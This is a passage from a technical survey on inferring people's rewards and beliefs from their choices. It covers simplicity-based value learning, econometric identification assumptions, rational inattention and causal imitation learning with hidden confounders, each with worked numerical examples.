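Armstrong and Mindermann's claim that simplicity favours the wrong answers depends on Conjecture 9, which remains unproved. Their weaker conclusion, that simplicity alone is not enough, doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if the plausible decomposition is the shortest in some language, someone has to choose that language, and no further observation of behaviour would reveal a bad choice.

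### Counting running time

A short program can take a very long time to run, so a learner might also penalise slow explanations. Kokotajlo thinks this makes more sense for a finite mind. The greedy decomposition would probably do badly under such a penalty, because its planner checks the reward for every action and each check runs the whole policy again. With 1,000 actions, it runs the policy 1,000 times.

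In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that include running time:

$$Kt(p,R) = \min\,[\,l(\alpha_p) + l(\alpha_R) + \log t\,]$$

$$KT(p,R) = \min\,[\,l(\alpha_p) + l(\alpha_R) + t\,]$$

Here $\alpha_p$ and $\alpha_R$ are programs for the planner and the reward function, $l$ is the length of a program, and $t$ is the time taken to compute the policy from them. Under $Kt$, running the policy 1,000 times instead of once adds only about 10 bits. Under $KT$, every extra step counts as much as an extra bit of program, so the greedy decomposition could have a very high complexity.

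By Proposition 10, the indifferent decomposition stays close to the minimum under both measures, because its planner ignores the reward function and runs the policy only once. The greedy and anti-greedy decompositions also stay close, but only if the planner can read the reward function's source code. It can then recognise a program that rewards actions for matching $\pi$, and run $\pi$ once instead of checking every action. For any other reward function, it works like the ordinary greedy planner.

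Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch the proof. As with Proposition 7, the result doesn't show that the plausible decomposition is longer than the degenerate ones. Kokotajlo notes that the plausible decomposition could still be the simplest when running time counts toward complexity.

Penalising the complexity of only one part doesn't work either, because the indifferent decomposition has the simplest possible reward function and the greedy one has an extremely simple planner. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate decompositions. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a planner could be indifferent in some states and greedy in others, which would divide the complexity between the planner and the reward function in almost any proportion.

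### Goals that are easier to describe than to achieve

Some researchers have tried to define an agent's goal as whatever would explain its behaviour most efficiently. *Goals and short descriptions* notes that most policies have no short description. A table of random choices between two actions in 1,000 situations takes about 1,000 bits, while a training algorithm and a reward function may produce equally detailed behaviour from far fewer. But the post also notes that any policy can be written as the result of training on a specially constructed reward function. And someone who always does the same thing has a very simple policy but doesn't necessarily have a goal.

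*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) instead scores a decision by how well it can be predicted from the hypothesis that the agent is optimising a utility function $U$. The score rises as the agent does better than chance at achieving $U$, but it also seems to rise as the agent does worse than chance, since $U$ then helps to predict what the agent will avoid. If so, a high score alone doesn't show whether the agent wants $U$ or its opposite.

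Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of intelligent agents, combines complexity with competence and disputes Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion. The proposal in Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) looks for a goal that is much easier to describe than any policy that achieves it equally well:

$$g(\pi) = \max_{U,M}\Big[\min_{\pi'} K(\pi') - K(U,M)\Big]$$

$U$ is a possible utility function, and $M$ represents the agent's initial beliefs. The minimum is over all policies $\pi'$ that, according to those beliefs, would achieve $U$ at least as well as $\pi$. A large $g$ means that the policy achieves a difficult goal that has a simple description.

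A goal that just rewards following $\pi$ takes about $K(\pi)$ bits to describe. A policy that does equally well takes about as many, so the goal's score, which is the difference, is about zero. If the rules of chess, a chess player's beliefs and the goal of winning take 10,000 bits in total, and the shortest program that plays as well as this player takes 10 million, then the goal of winning scores 9.99 million. The goal of losing gets a negative score, because a very short program can lose at least as reliably as a strong player who is trying to win.

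This method rejects both the greedy explanation and the sign flip because it assumes that agents are good at getting what they want. It therefore excludes the possibility that someone wants to lose at chess and wins by mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann say a learner needs this sort of normative assumption, so Kosoy's proposal is an alternative to using simplicity alone and doesn't refute their theorem.

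The chess example also depends on limiting computing time. With unlimited time, a short program could play perfectly by examining every possible game, so the goal of winning would get a low score. One reader objected more generally that a program that searches for the best policy needs only a goal, a search method and a number that sets how far to search. Because a short formula can specify an enormous number, a very capable agent could have a small $g$. Kosoy agreed, called the version without time limits a toy model, and said that a realistic version would count computing resources as well as program length.

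It is also unclear whether this method would find a unique goal. Kosoy conjectured that if a policy is optimal for two utility functions, the two must be essentially equivalent around the outcomes it leads to. A reader pointed out that we can change the utility of anything that follows an action the agent never takes. Kosoy accepted that the conjecture was false as stated and suggested repairs. Another reader then described two utility functions that are not equivalent even though, under certain assumptions about the agent's beliefs, always taking the same action is best for both.

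Kosoy expects the inferred goal to become more or less exact only as $g$ grows without limit, but an agent that capable would need no help. When a helper infers the goal of a less capable agent, errors in the inferred goal could cancel out the benefit of pursuing it more effectively. Kosoy suggests giving the helper an advantage over the person, such as faster computers.

If the person's initial beliefs are also unknown, Kosoy proposes inferring the product of beliefs and utilities, because some changes to both leave the decision problem the same. As with Savage's bets, the product wouldn't show how likely the person thought each outcome was.

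## Assumptions that let beliefs and preferences be recovered together

Economists estimate preferences from real choices even though they have no general rule for picking the right decomposition. They usually assume that people choose by the softmax rule or something close to it, which fixes most of the planner. Different combinations of beliefs and rewards can still explain the same choices, so economists need a further assumption that fixes one in order to estimate the other from the data.

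### Assuming that people know the dynamics

The most common assumption is rational expectations, which sets $B$ equal to $T$. In the world with ten states and three actions, this removes 270 unknowns, but the policy still provides only 20 numbers to determine 30 rewards. Researchers therefore fix the reward of one action, the anchor action, in each state. This leaves 20 unknown rewards, which the policy can determine if the learner also knows the discount factor and the noise level.

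If $k$ is the anchor action, the softmax rule gives $V(s) = Q(s,k) - \sigma \log \pi(k|s)$. Replacing $Q$ with its definition gives

$$V(s) = r(s,k) - \sigma \log \pi(k|s) + \beta \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,k)\,V(s')$$

The learner knows everything here except $V$. There is one linear equation for each state, and because $\beta$ is below 1, the equations have exactly one solution. Putting $V$ into the earlier formula for recovering rewards gives the reward of every other action.

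In the door example, suppose the learner knows that staying in room A gives a reward of 0.1 and that each step in room B gives a reward of 1, so the value of being in B is 10. The person stays in A about once in 3,000 steps, and the logarithm of that frequency is $-8$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the equation for A is $V(A) = 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.9\,V(A)$, so $V(A)$ is 9. The reward for going is therefore $9 - 0.9 \times 10 = 0$, which is correct.

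Economists often set the anchor's reward to zero because they have no better figure. Doing this in both rooms would make B worth 0 and A worth 8, and would assign a reward of 8 to going. As with the shaped reward, we would then wrongly predict that the person will keep pushing a broken door. Zero is easier to defend when the anchor is a firm's permanent exit from a market, because the firm earns nothing there afterward.

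Whether people know the dynamics depends on how they could have learned them. *Dynamic Decisions under Subjective Expectations* (An, Hu and Xiao, 2018) summarises Manski's argument that each generation can learn them by watching the one before. The argument fails if the economy changes in between, or if young people see only part of what happened to their elders. A commuter probably knows how often the usual train is late, but few people have good evidence about how long they will live. Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2017), whom An and colleagues cite, compared survey answers with actuarial tables and found large errors in people's beliefs about their own survival. They estimated that these errors lead young people to save 30% too little and retired people to spend their savings 15% too slowly.

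Choices in a single environment can't expose such errors, because some reward function fits them under any beliefs.

### Separating patience from taste

Such choices don't reveal the discount factor either. An and colleagues explain that Abbring and Daljord (2016) narrow it down with an exclusion restriction, which relies on a variable that changes where actions lead without changing the rewards.

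Suppose an illness has two strains. A bitter medicine raises the chance of recovery by 0.2 for one strain and by 0.4 for the other, but tastes and costs the same for both. If being well tomorrow is worth 10 more than being ill, with $\sigma = 1$ the log-odds of taking the medicine should differ between the strains by $\beta \times 0.2 \times 10 = 2\beta$. An observed difference of 1.8 gives a discount factor of 0.9. In general, the value of being well also depends on $\beta$, so the equation can have more than one solution.

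This method also needs rational expectations. Patients who don't know that the medicine works better against one strain will take it equally often for both. The learner will then conclude that $\beta$ is zero, meaning that the patients care nothing about tomorrow.

### When the reward is known

A learner can also fix the rewards and leave the beliefs free. Rearranging the softmax rule gives

$$\sigma \log \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(a'|s)} - \big[r(s,a) - r(s,a')\big] = \beta \sum_{s'} \big[B(s'|s,a) - B(s'|s,a')\big] V(s')$$

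If the rewards are known, whatever remains on the left must reflect what the person expects.

Professional tennis looks like a good place to try this, because players have strong reasons to want to win. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, gave the server a reward of 1 for winning a service game and 0 for losing it. Their data came from the Match Charting Project, whose contributors record matches point by point. It typically covered 100 to 200 service games for each pairing of server and receiver. The server aims each serve at the receiver's left, right or body. The relevant beliefs are about the chances that each kind of serve lands in and that the server wins the point if it does. The model lets both chances depend on the score and, to allow for muscle memory, on the directions of the last two first serves.

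If both players were using equilibrium strategies, all three directions would give the server the same chance of winning. Anderson and colleagues rejected equal chances of winning a point for nine of the ten pairings in their main test. They then calculated that the best serves against an opponent who didn't adapt would raise Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71% to 91.5%. The gain is so large partly because the scoring system magnifies small advantages. A server who wins 55% of points instead of 50% wins about 62% of games.

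To find out why players miss these gains, Anderson and colleagues compared models in which servers plan for the whole game, the current point or only the current serve. The model of planning for the current point usually fitted best. Given the beliefs inferred under this model, the players' serves were close to the best available. The researchers therefore attribute the missed gains more to mistaken beliefs about each player's strengths and weaknesses than to any inability to optimise.

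Knowing the rewards isn't enough to determine every belief. With three serve directions, the server's choices in each state give only two independent odds, but even a second serve involves three believed chances of winning the point. Researchers therefore also need to restrict how beliefs vary from state to state. Anderson and colleagues described the true probabilities with a 32-parameter formula instead of 1,788 separate numbers.

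Anderson and colleagues' evidence of error also depends on how they model muscle memory. When they left it out, they rejected the hypothesis of equal chances of winning a point for only two of the ten pairings. *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) analyzed nearly half a million serves and found that men's win rates matched equilibrium very closely. Anderson and colleagues argue that earlier tests of this kind averaged away the differences by pooling serves with different histories.

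Even in professional sport, the reward may not be as obvious as it looks. Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, used the same database to study how much risk players take with their serves. Dupuy assumes that players optimise perfectly but may enjoy winning a long rally more than winning with the serve alone. If a serve lands in, let $f$ be the chance of winning with one shot and $k$ the chance of winning a longer rally. The player maximises the chance of winning with $f + k$ replaced by

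$$f + m k$$

where $m$ is the relative value of a point won in a rally. For 119 of the 151 players the estimate of $m$ was above 1, and for 76 of them the difference was statistically significant. Without this preference, players would win about 0.4 percentage points more of the points they serve. Dupuy estimates that this would add $33,000 to a player's expected prize money at the US Open.

But $m$ multiplies $k$, so $m$ could equally describe a player who cares only about winning and overestimates their chance of winning a rally. With $m = 1.1$, a player who values points won in rallies 10% more would choose exactly the same serves as one who thinks those points are 10% more likely than they are. Dupuy's findings don't directly conflict with those of Anderson and colleagues, because they concern different decisions, but both sets of findings depend on assumptions about the players that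 the serves can't confirm.

### Using a deadline

An and colleagues (*Journal of Econometrics*, 2021) treat both beliefs and rewards as unknown but assume that neither changes over time. Their method uses the way behaviour changes as a deadline approaches and the future matters less, while immediate rewards stay the same.

In a stationary world, the log-policy is the reward function that fits any beliefs. Assuming a fixed reward function rules it out if the person's choice frequencies change from one evening to the next, because the log-policy then changes too.

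Their argument is easiest to follow with two states. Suppose someone has four more evenings on which they may take a pill, and health has no further value to them after that. Only an ill person has a choice, $\sigma$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.9. Two beliefs matter:

- $g$ is how much the person thinks the pill raises an ill person's chance of waking up well.
- $h$ is how much likelier they think a well person is to wake up well than an ill person who skips the pill.

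Let $D_t$ be how much more it is worth to be well than ill on evening $t$, and let $c$ be the immediate reward for taking the pill minus that for skipping it. The log-odds of taking it are

$$\xi_t = c + \beta g\,D_{t+1}$$

Subtracting the previous evening's equation removes $c$, since it doesn't change:

$$\Delta \xi_t = \beta g\,\Delta D_{t+1}$$

The value of being well also follows a rule. If $w$ is the reward for being well minus that for being ill and skipping the pill, then

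$$D_t = w + \log \pi_t(\text{skip}) + \beta h\,D_{t+1}$$

The logarithm appears because an ill person has an extra option, which is worth more the less often they skip. Subtracting the previous evening's equation removes $w$. Using the equation for $\Delta\xi_t$ to replace the changes in $D$ then leaves

$$\Delta \xi_{t-1} = \beta g\,\Delta \log \pi_t(\text{skip}) + \beta h\,\Delta \xi_t$$

Everything in this equation is observable except $g$ and $h$. Four evenings provide two such equations, which is enough to find both.

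Suppose, for example, that ill people take the pill 49.0%, 47.6%, 44.4% and 37.8% of the time on the four evenings. With unrounded frequencies, the equations are

$$-0.0585 = 0.9g \times 0.0589 - 0.9h \times 0.1280$$

$$-0.1280 = 0.9g \times 0.1127 - 0.9h \times 0.2747$$

and their solution is $g = 0.2$ and $h = 0.6$. The person thinks the pill raises the chance of recovery by 20 percentage points.

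Choices depend only on differences between believed probabilities, so the learner needs one belief from elsewhere to find the probabilities themselves. If the person knows that an ill person who skips the pill has a 30% chance of waking up well, they must believe the chance is 50% with the pill and 90% for someone who is already well. Fixing the anchor action's rewards then gives the rest. A learner that sees the final evening can also infer $c$ directly, because the person has no future to consider then. The log-odds on that evening are $-0.5$, whatever the person believes about the pill.

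With $J$ states, the general method needs $2J$ consecutive periods and the person's beliefs for the anchor action in one state. If the learner knows those beliefs in every state, it needs only $J+1$ periods, or it can use all $2J$ periods and estimate the discount factor as well.

Even a unique solution can be very hard to estimate. In the pill example, an error of a quarter of a percentage point in the first evening's frequency would move $g$ by about 1.8, yet $g$ is a difference between probabilities and cannot exceed 1. Sampling error would typically be about a quarter of a point even with 40,000 ill people observed that evening. An and colleagues recognise that solving the equations directly can be unstable, so they fit the whole model by maximum likelihood. When they tested this on 2,500 simulated people with false beliefs, the standard errors were at most 0.16 for the rewards but exceeded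 0.3 for some believed probabilities.

The assumption that beliefs stay fixed is more plausible for people with long experience than for those trying something new. Someone who takes a useless pill for several evenings may begin to doubt that it works and take it less often. The learner would then wrongly attribute the decline to the deadline.

### When there is no deadline

In a stationary world, the frequencies don't change from one period to the next. An and colleagues replace time with an extra state variable $w$ that satisfies two conditions. People must have rational expectations about how $w$ changes and treat it as independent of the other variable $x$:

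$$B(x',w'|x,w,a) = B(x'|x,a)\,T(w'|w,a)$$

The reward must also be linear in $w$, so that $r(x,w,a) = r_1(x,a) + r_2(x,a)\,w$, and the learner must know the person's beliefs about $x$ under the anchor action, whose reward is set to zero.

The price of the pill could play this role. If price enters the reward linearly, each extra dollar changes the immediate reward by the same amount. When the price rises from $3 to $4 and then to $5, any difference between the two changes in the log-odds must therefore come from the value of the future. The learner first calculates the value of the anchor action in each state from the choice frequencies. It then compares these differences with how the value of the future changes with price, and solves for the beliefs about $x$. This requires $w$ to take at least two more values than $x$.

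An ordinary exclusion restriction is the special case in which $r_2$ is zero and $w$ doesn't affect rewards. Linearity is a weaker assumption, but it can still fail. If people mind a rise from $9 to $10 more than one from $3 to $4, the learner will mistake that reaction for a belief about their health.

### What households expect from a second income

An and colleagues applied the finite-horizon method to 1,767 American women between the ages of 39 and 60, using data from a long-running survey of families. Each year a household decides whether the wife works. Household income is low (up to $17,000), medium, or high (above $150,000), and the model assumes that working life ends at 60. The method can't estimate one of the beliefs, so they assumed that high-income households with a working wife know the true probabilities.

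The estimated beliefs were far from the true dynamics. Among households in which the wife did not work, 92% of those with a medium income had a medium income again the next year, but the estimates imply that they saw only a 56% chance of this. Low-income households in this group apparently saw a 25% chance of having a high income a year later, when the actual chance was 0.2%.

It is hard to believe that so many families earning under $17,000 expected to earn over $150,000 within a year. The estimated beliefs may partly reflect other things. The model assumes that all the women have the same rewards at every age, so if some leave work because of their health or a husband's retirement, it can only explain this by how close they are to 60. It also sets the reward for not working to zero at every income, so a household gains nothing from a higher income in a year when the wife doesn't work. Because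 the estimation works backwards from age 60, this assumption can distort the estimated beliefs as well as the rewards.

An and colleagues then simulated what would happen if the households learned the true probabilities. At age 55, the share of low-income women working would rise from 45.9% to 47.5%, while the share of high-income women working would fall from 65.0% to 61.2%. These effects are small for such large changes in belief, which suggests that beliefs are hard to infer from this behaviour because very different expectations lead to nearly the same choices.

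In the application, all these women share one set of beliefs, but the theory allows for several hidden types. An and colleagues show how to use each person's repeated choices to infer how each type behaves. The same argument then applies to each type separately.

### What firms expect from their rivals

A firm's profits depend on what its rivals do. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan, 2021) describes the standard model, in which each firm chooses its best strategy given the strategies its rivals actually use. Rivals' behaviour is therefore part of the dynamics each firm faces, and the usual equilibrium assumption is a form of rational expectations.

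Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2020), in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games When Players' Beliefs Are Not in Equilibrium*, use an exclusion restriction to relax the assumption that players' beliefs are in equilibrium. In their study of where McDonald's and Burger King opened restaurants in the United Kingdom, they assume that a rival's existing network affects what a firm expects the rival to do next but doesn't directly affect the firm's own profit.

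A one-period version shows how this helps. Let $z$ be the distance to the rival's nearest restaurant and $b(z)$ the firm's believed probability that the rival will open in a given market. The firm's log-odds of opening there are

$$\alpha + \delta\,b(z)$$

where $\alpha$ is the value of opening without competition and $\delta$ is the effect of facing the rival. Suppose the rival actually opens in 80% of nearby markets, 60% of those at a medium distance and 20% of distant ones, while the firm's log-odds are $-1$, $-0.5$ and 0. If the firm's beliefs were correct everywhere, these three points would lie on a straight line. They don't, so either some beliefs are wrong or the exclusion restriction is.

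To measure the error, the researcher needs to know the firm's beliefs at two distances. Aguirregabiria and Magesan assume that firms predict their rivals correctly in markets close to the rivals' existing restaurants. If that assumption holds at the nearby and medium distances here, $\delta$ is $-2.5$ and $\alpha$ is 1. The log-odds of 0 in distant markets then imply a believed probability of 40%, twice the true one. A researcher who assumed correct beliefs everywhere and fitted a straight line would estimate $\delta$ at about $-1.6$ and so underestimate how harmful competition is.

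A similar bias appeared in the real data. Burger King's beliefs about McDonald's appeared to be wrong, and assuming they were right substantially weakened the estimated effect of competition. The exclusion restriction is plausible if last year's McDonald's restaurants matter to Burger King only as a guide to this year's. It fails if McDonald's had already picked the towns where people buy the most burgers, because its locations would then also indicate how much profit Burger King could make there.

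### Asking people what they expect

Researchers can ask people for probabilities directly in surveys. If a person's reported probabilities $\hat B$ equal the believed dynamics $B$ that the person acts on, the learner can put $\hat B$ in place of $T$ in the anchor-action method and solve for the rewards. This works no matter how false the beliefs are.

Manski has long argued for collecting data on people's expectations, and An and colleagues list several studies that use them. Van der Klaauw and Wolpin (2008), for example, studied saving using people's own expectations about when they would retire and how long they would live. Surveys can also supply the single belief that the deadline method needs. Heimer and colleagues found that people's survival beliefs match the actuarial tables at about age 68, and An and colleagues cite this to support assuming that people know the true probabilities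 in some states. Most historical data, however, were collected without asking people what they expected.

An inaccurate report of a belief leads to an inaccurate inferred reward. The person who cares only about recovery takes a free pill 60% of the time, so the believed gain multiplied by the value of recovery is 0.4. If they act on a gain of 0.2 but report 0.4, the learner will put the value of recovery at 1 instead of 2. Across a group, random errors make choices look less responsive to beliefs rather than cancelling out. In a simple linear regression, errors that vary as much as the beliefs would halve the estimated value.

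A tennis experiment with college players gives a reason to doubt what people say about their own decisions. *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (2026) compared where players said they were aiming with where their serves were centred. The stated targets were more aggressive than was optimal for them, but the serves were centred further inside the court and much closer to the optimum. The players reported targets rather than probabilities, but a learner that took their reports at face value would have inferred that they were more reckless than they were.

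Paying people for accurate answers helps only if money is worth the same to them whatever the outcome, as Tsakas's example of the paralysed man's wife showed. Without such payments, researchers have to rely on people being willing to report the beliefs they act on.

### When people choose how much to find out

The methods so far assume that a person's beliefs are fixed before they choose, but shoppers can read the label and patients can look up a drug. In models of rational inattention, people start with a prior belief about the payoffs and decide how much more to learn, weighing the benefit of a better choice against the effort it takes. In *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, Kristensen and Zhu (2026) examine when a researcher can recover both the payoffs and the prior, even if the prior is wrong.

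Let $v_j$ be the payoff of option $j$, $\lambda$ the unit cost of information and $\mu$ the prior. If the cost is proportional to how much the person expects to reduce their uncertainty, measured by Shannon's mutual information, the best strategy is to choose option $j$ with probability

$$P_j(v) = \frac{P_j^0 \exp(v_j/\lambda)}{\sum_l P_l^0 \exp(v_l/\lambda)}, \qquad P_j^0 = \int P_j(v)\,d\mu(v)$$

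This is softmax choice with each option weighted by $P_j^0$, how often the person expects to choose it before learning anything. The actual payoffs enter through the exponentials, and the prior enters only through the weights.

Suppose a product is worth 1 to a buyer if it is good and $-1$ if it is bad, and not buying is worth 0. The buyer purchases it 87% of the time when it is good and 48% of the time when it is bad. The log-odds of buying and the payoffs both differ by 2 between the two cases, so $\lambda$ is 1. The midpoint of the log-odds gives a weight on buying of about 0.72. In this model, a buyer would have that weight only if they initially believed the product had a 60% chance of being good. If half of such products are good, the buyer's prior is too optimistic.

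Someone with a correct prior of 50% who valued the product 0.19 more, whether it was good or bad, would buy just as often as the optimist. To tell them apart, the learner can change something the buyer already knows, such as the price. With a discount worth 0.2, the optimist would buy a bad product 83% of the time and the other buyer 86%.

Kristensen and Zhu prove a general version of this result. The payoffs and the prior can have almost any form, but the researcher must observe everything that makes one person's choices differ from another's. Some features must affect only what the person knows beforehand, others only what they have to find out, and others only the cost of attention, and the researcher must know which are which. That is reasonable when shoppers can see the price on the shelf but have to look for a defect inside the box. If shoppers overlook a fee that the researcher assumes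 they know, the researcher will wrongly attribute the effect on their choices to their tastes or their prior.

If people also differ in ways the researcher can't observe, Kristensen and Zhu can still recover how people value the features they have to find out about. They can't in general recover the prior or how people value the features they already know. They can recover the value of the known features if the prior is close enough to the true distribution, but then the method relies on something close to rational expectations.

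### What each assumption leaves open

Every row of this table takes the form of the choice rule as given.

| Assumption | What it fixes | What is left open | Can data test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational expectations, with an anchor action | Beliefs, and then the other actions' rewards | The discount factor, and whether the anchor's reward is right | Not with choices from one environment; surveys of beliefs can help |
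| Known rewards | The differences in expected value that beliefs must explain | Individual beliefs, unless they follow a simple pattern across states | Not with the same choices, because an unusual taste can look like a false belief |
| Fixed beliefs and rewards before a deadline | Differences between believed probabilities | Their levels, until one belief is known | Partly; extra periods may not fit, but the known belief has to be taken on trust |
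| An extra variable with correct beliefs and a linear effect on reward | Beliefs about the other variable, and the rewards | Beliefs under the anchor action | Partly, if the variable takes more values than the method needs |
| A rival's network affects beliefs but not profits | Beliefs and the effect of competition, once beliefs are known at two points | The beliefs at those two points | It allows a test of correct beliefs, but only if the restriction itself holds |
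| Accurate reports of beliefs | Beliefs, and then rewards with an anchor | Whether people act on what they report | Outcomes show whether reports are true, not whether people act on them |
| Rational inattention with no hidden differences between people | Payoffs, the cost of attention and the prior | The scale and zero point of payoffs, and which features people already know | Partly; different pairs of payoffs should give the same cost of attention |

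## What causal inference adds: watching, intervening and hidden causes

So far, the learner has either known the true dynamics or been able to find them by counting how often each outcome followed each action. Counting works only if the learner sees everything that influences both the person's action and its outcome. But people often act on things that aren't recorded, such as how ill a patient looks. The learner can then get the dynamics wrong, and so infer the wrong values, however many demonstrations it has.

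### Seeing a treatment and setting it

Suppose a disease is severe in half of a doctor's patients and mild in the rest. The doctor can tell which cases are severe, but the records show only who received treatment and who survived.

| | Severe | Mild |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with treatment | 50% | 95% |
| Survival without treatment | 20% | 90% |
| Share the doctor treats | 95% | 30% |

Treatment helps both groups. Survival would be 72.5% if everyone were treated and 55% if nobody were. But treatment looks harmful when we compare the patients who received it with those who didn't, because survival is 61% among the treated and 85% among the untreated. This difference arises because severe cases make up 76% of the treated patients and only 7% of the untreated ones.

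A structural causal model, a framework that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, makes the difference precise. Each variable in the model is a function of its direct causes and of background factors, whose values come from outside the model with certain probabilities. With $S$ for severity, $A$ for treatment, $Y$ for survival and $U$ for the background factors, the doctor's case is

$$S \leftarrow f_S(U_S), \qquad A \leftarrow f_A(S, U_A), \qquad Y \leftarrow f_Y(S, A, U_Y)$$

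An intervention, written $do(A=1)$, replaces the function $f_A$ with the constant 1 and leaves the other functions alone. Everyone then receives treatment, whatever the doctor would have decided. Seeing that a patient received treatment is evidence that the case was severe, but setting the treatment is not:

$$P(Y{=}1|A{=}1) = \sum_s P(Y{=}1|s, A{=}1)\,P(s|A{=}1) = 0.5 \times 0.76 + 0.95 \times 0.24 \approx 0.61$$

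$$P(Y{=}1|do(A{=}1)) = \sum_s P(Y{=}1|s, A{=}1)\,P(s) = 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.5 = 0.725$$

The true dynamics $T$ are probabilities of the second kind, because they describe what an action would do, regardless of who took it or why. In *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call the assumption that both kinds of probability are equal "causal consistency". This assumption generally fails when there is a hidden confounder, an unrecorded variable (here, severity) that affects both the action and what follows.

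### From a wrong effect to a wrong value

Suppose a learner takes the observed gap as the effect of treatment. It also assumes that the doctor follows the softmax rule with $\sigma = 1$, knows the dynamics, and sees no drawback to treating. The doctor treats 62.5% of all patients, which gives log-odds of 0.51. The observed gap is $0.608 - 0.853$, or about $-0.245$. The learner therefore puts the value of survival at $0.51 / (-0.245)$, or about $-2.1$, and concludes from the negative sign that the doctor wants patients to die.

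A randomised trial would correct the learner's estimate of the treatment's effect. If a coin toss decided who received treatment, severity would be the same in both groups on average, and the learner would find the true average effect of 0.175. Repeating the calculation with this effect gives a value of survival of 2.9. The sign is now right, but the figure is still wrong because the doctor acts on knowing that treatment adds 0.3 to the chance of survival in severe cases and only 0.05 in mild ones, while the learner assumes the doctor acts on the average.

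Recording severity corrects both the estimated effect of treatment and the explanation of the doctor's choices. The log-odds of treatment are 2.94 for severe cases and $-0.85$ for mild ones, so the doctor treats fewer than half of the mild cases. A doctor who valued survival and knew the treatment's effects would treat more than half of them if treatment had no cost, so the learner can see that it was wrong to assume no cost. A value of about 15.2 for survival and a cost of about 1.6 per treatment fit both groups.

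Even this answer relies on rational expectations. Another doctor might see no downside to treating, value survival at 9.8, and wrongly believe that treatment lowers a mild patient's chance of survival by about 9 percentage points. This doctor would treat the same share of each group as the first doctor. Better patient data corrects the learner's estimate of $T$ but doesn't reveal the doctor's believed dynamics $B$.

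If nobody recorded severity and a trial is impossible, an accident may help. Suppose the drug sometimes runs out for reasons unrelated to how ill the patients are. Survival is 70% on ordinary days and 55% on days without the drug. The 15-point difference comes entirely from the 62.5% of patients who would otherwise have received the drug, so the effect on them is $0.15/0.625 = 0.24$. This is higher than the average effect of 0.175 because most of the patients this doctor treats are severe cases. The stock of the drug serves as an instrumental variable, which is something that changes the treatment and affects survival only through it.

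In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) distinguish variables that the expert sees and the learner doesn't, such as severity, from noise that neither of them sees. Their method uses the earlier history of each demonstration as an instrument, so that history must be unrelated to the noise affecting the current action.

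### What the records can establish alone

Without any of these additions, the learner can still put limits on the effect. For any action $a$,

$$P(y|a)\,P(a) \;\le\; P(y|do(a)) \;\le\; P(y|a)\,P(a) + 1 - P(a)$$

The lower limit is reached if everyone who did not receive $a$ would have had the bad outcome with it, and the upper limit if they would all have had the good one. In the doctor's case, survival would be between 38% and 75.5% if everyone received treatment, and between 32% and 94.5% if nobody did. Treatment could therefore lower survival by as much as 56.5 percentage points or raise it by as much as 43.5.

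With two actions and two outcomes, this range is always 100 points wide and includes zero, so such records can never show whether treatment helps. A learner that explained the doctor's overall log-odds by a single treatment effect within this range could infer any value of survival above 1.2 or below $-0.9$.

Ruan and colleagues use bounds of this kind to prove that, if hidden variables may affect both rewards and transitions, there is some world that fits the demonstrations in which every policy available to the imitator does worse than the expert's. In the doctor's case, such a world is one where the treated patients who survived would have died without treatment, and the untreated patients who survived would have died with it. The doctor saves 70% of patients, but in that world treating everyone would save 38% and treating no one would save 32%. The actual world is much more favorable,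 but the imitator can't tell which world it is in.

If hidden variables affect only the rewards or only the transitions, planning for the worst case within the bounds can sometimes guarantee that the imitator matches the expert. An algorithm that plans this way did better than two standard imitation methods in a simulated driving task where only the expert knew about conditions such as a slippery road.

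### Copying someone who sees more

Hidden causes can also make imitation go wrong, even though it seemed to avoid the problem of separating values from dynamics by only reproducing the policy. Suppose an imitator can't see severity, so it copies the treatment rate in the doctor's records and treats a random 62.5% of patients. Survival falls from 70% under the doctor to 66% under the imitator.

The loss can be much larger. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, imagine learning to drive from drone footage of a motorway. The drone records the cars' speeds and positions, but the driver also reacts to the tail light of the car in front, which isn't visible from above. In their simple version, the right action depends on both the recorded positions and the light, and the light is equally likely to be on or off whatever the positions are.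 The driver always chooses correctly and earns a reward of 1. An imitator that perfectly reproduces the driver's recorded behaviour earns 0.5 on average, as would any other rule based only on the footage.

Zhang and colleagues prove when a learner can safely copy an expert. The learner needs a causal diagram, which shows which variables directly affect which others and which may share hidden causes. It must then find a set of variables it can observe that blocks every path between the action and the outcome, except the paths that carry the action's own effects. If the learner chooses each action as often as the expert does given those variables, it performs as well as the expert. If no such set exists, no method can guarantee this in every world that fits the diagram.

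This differs from being able to learn the effects of actions. An imitator can match an expert without learning what the expert was rewarded for, as long as nothing hidden affects both the action and the reward. Conversely, Zhang and colleagues give a case where a learner with data on the outcome could work out the result of every rule available to it, but each rule would earn half the expert's reward.

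Giving the imitator more variables can also make it perform worse. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) describe a simulated four-legged robot that crosses a maze. The expert sees which way the robot faces, but the imitator has only a compass, whose reading depends on the robot's orientation and a hidden wind. During the demonstrations, the compass reading correlates with the expert's turns. An imitator that relies on the compass steers into walls when the wind changes. A learner needs the causal diagram to know that it should take severity into account and ignore the compass.

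Tagor and colleagues tested this in simulated mazes and similar tasks. Methods that ignored hidden causes almost never reached the goal. Earlier causal methods achieved 84–89% of the expert's performance in a medium maze but only 13–71% in a large one, because small errors accumulated or training became unstable. Two new methods averaged 90% of the expert's success rate across all the tasks. The researchers knew the causal diagram because they had designed the hidden causes, but someone applying these methods to human behaviour would have to draw the diagram and justify it.

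### Inferring rewards with hidden causes

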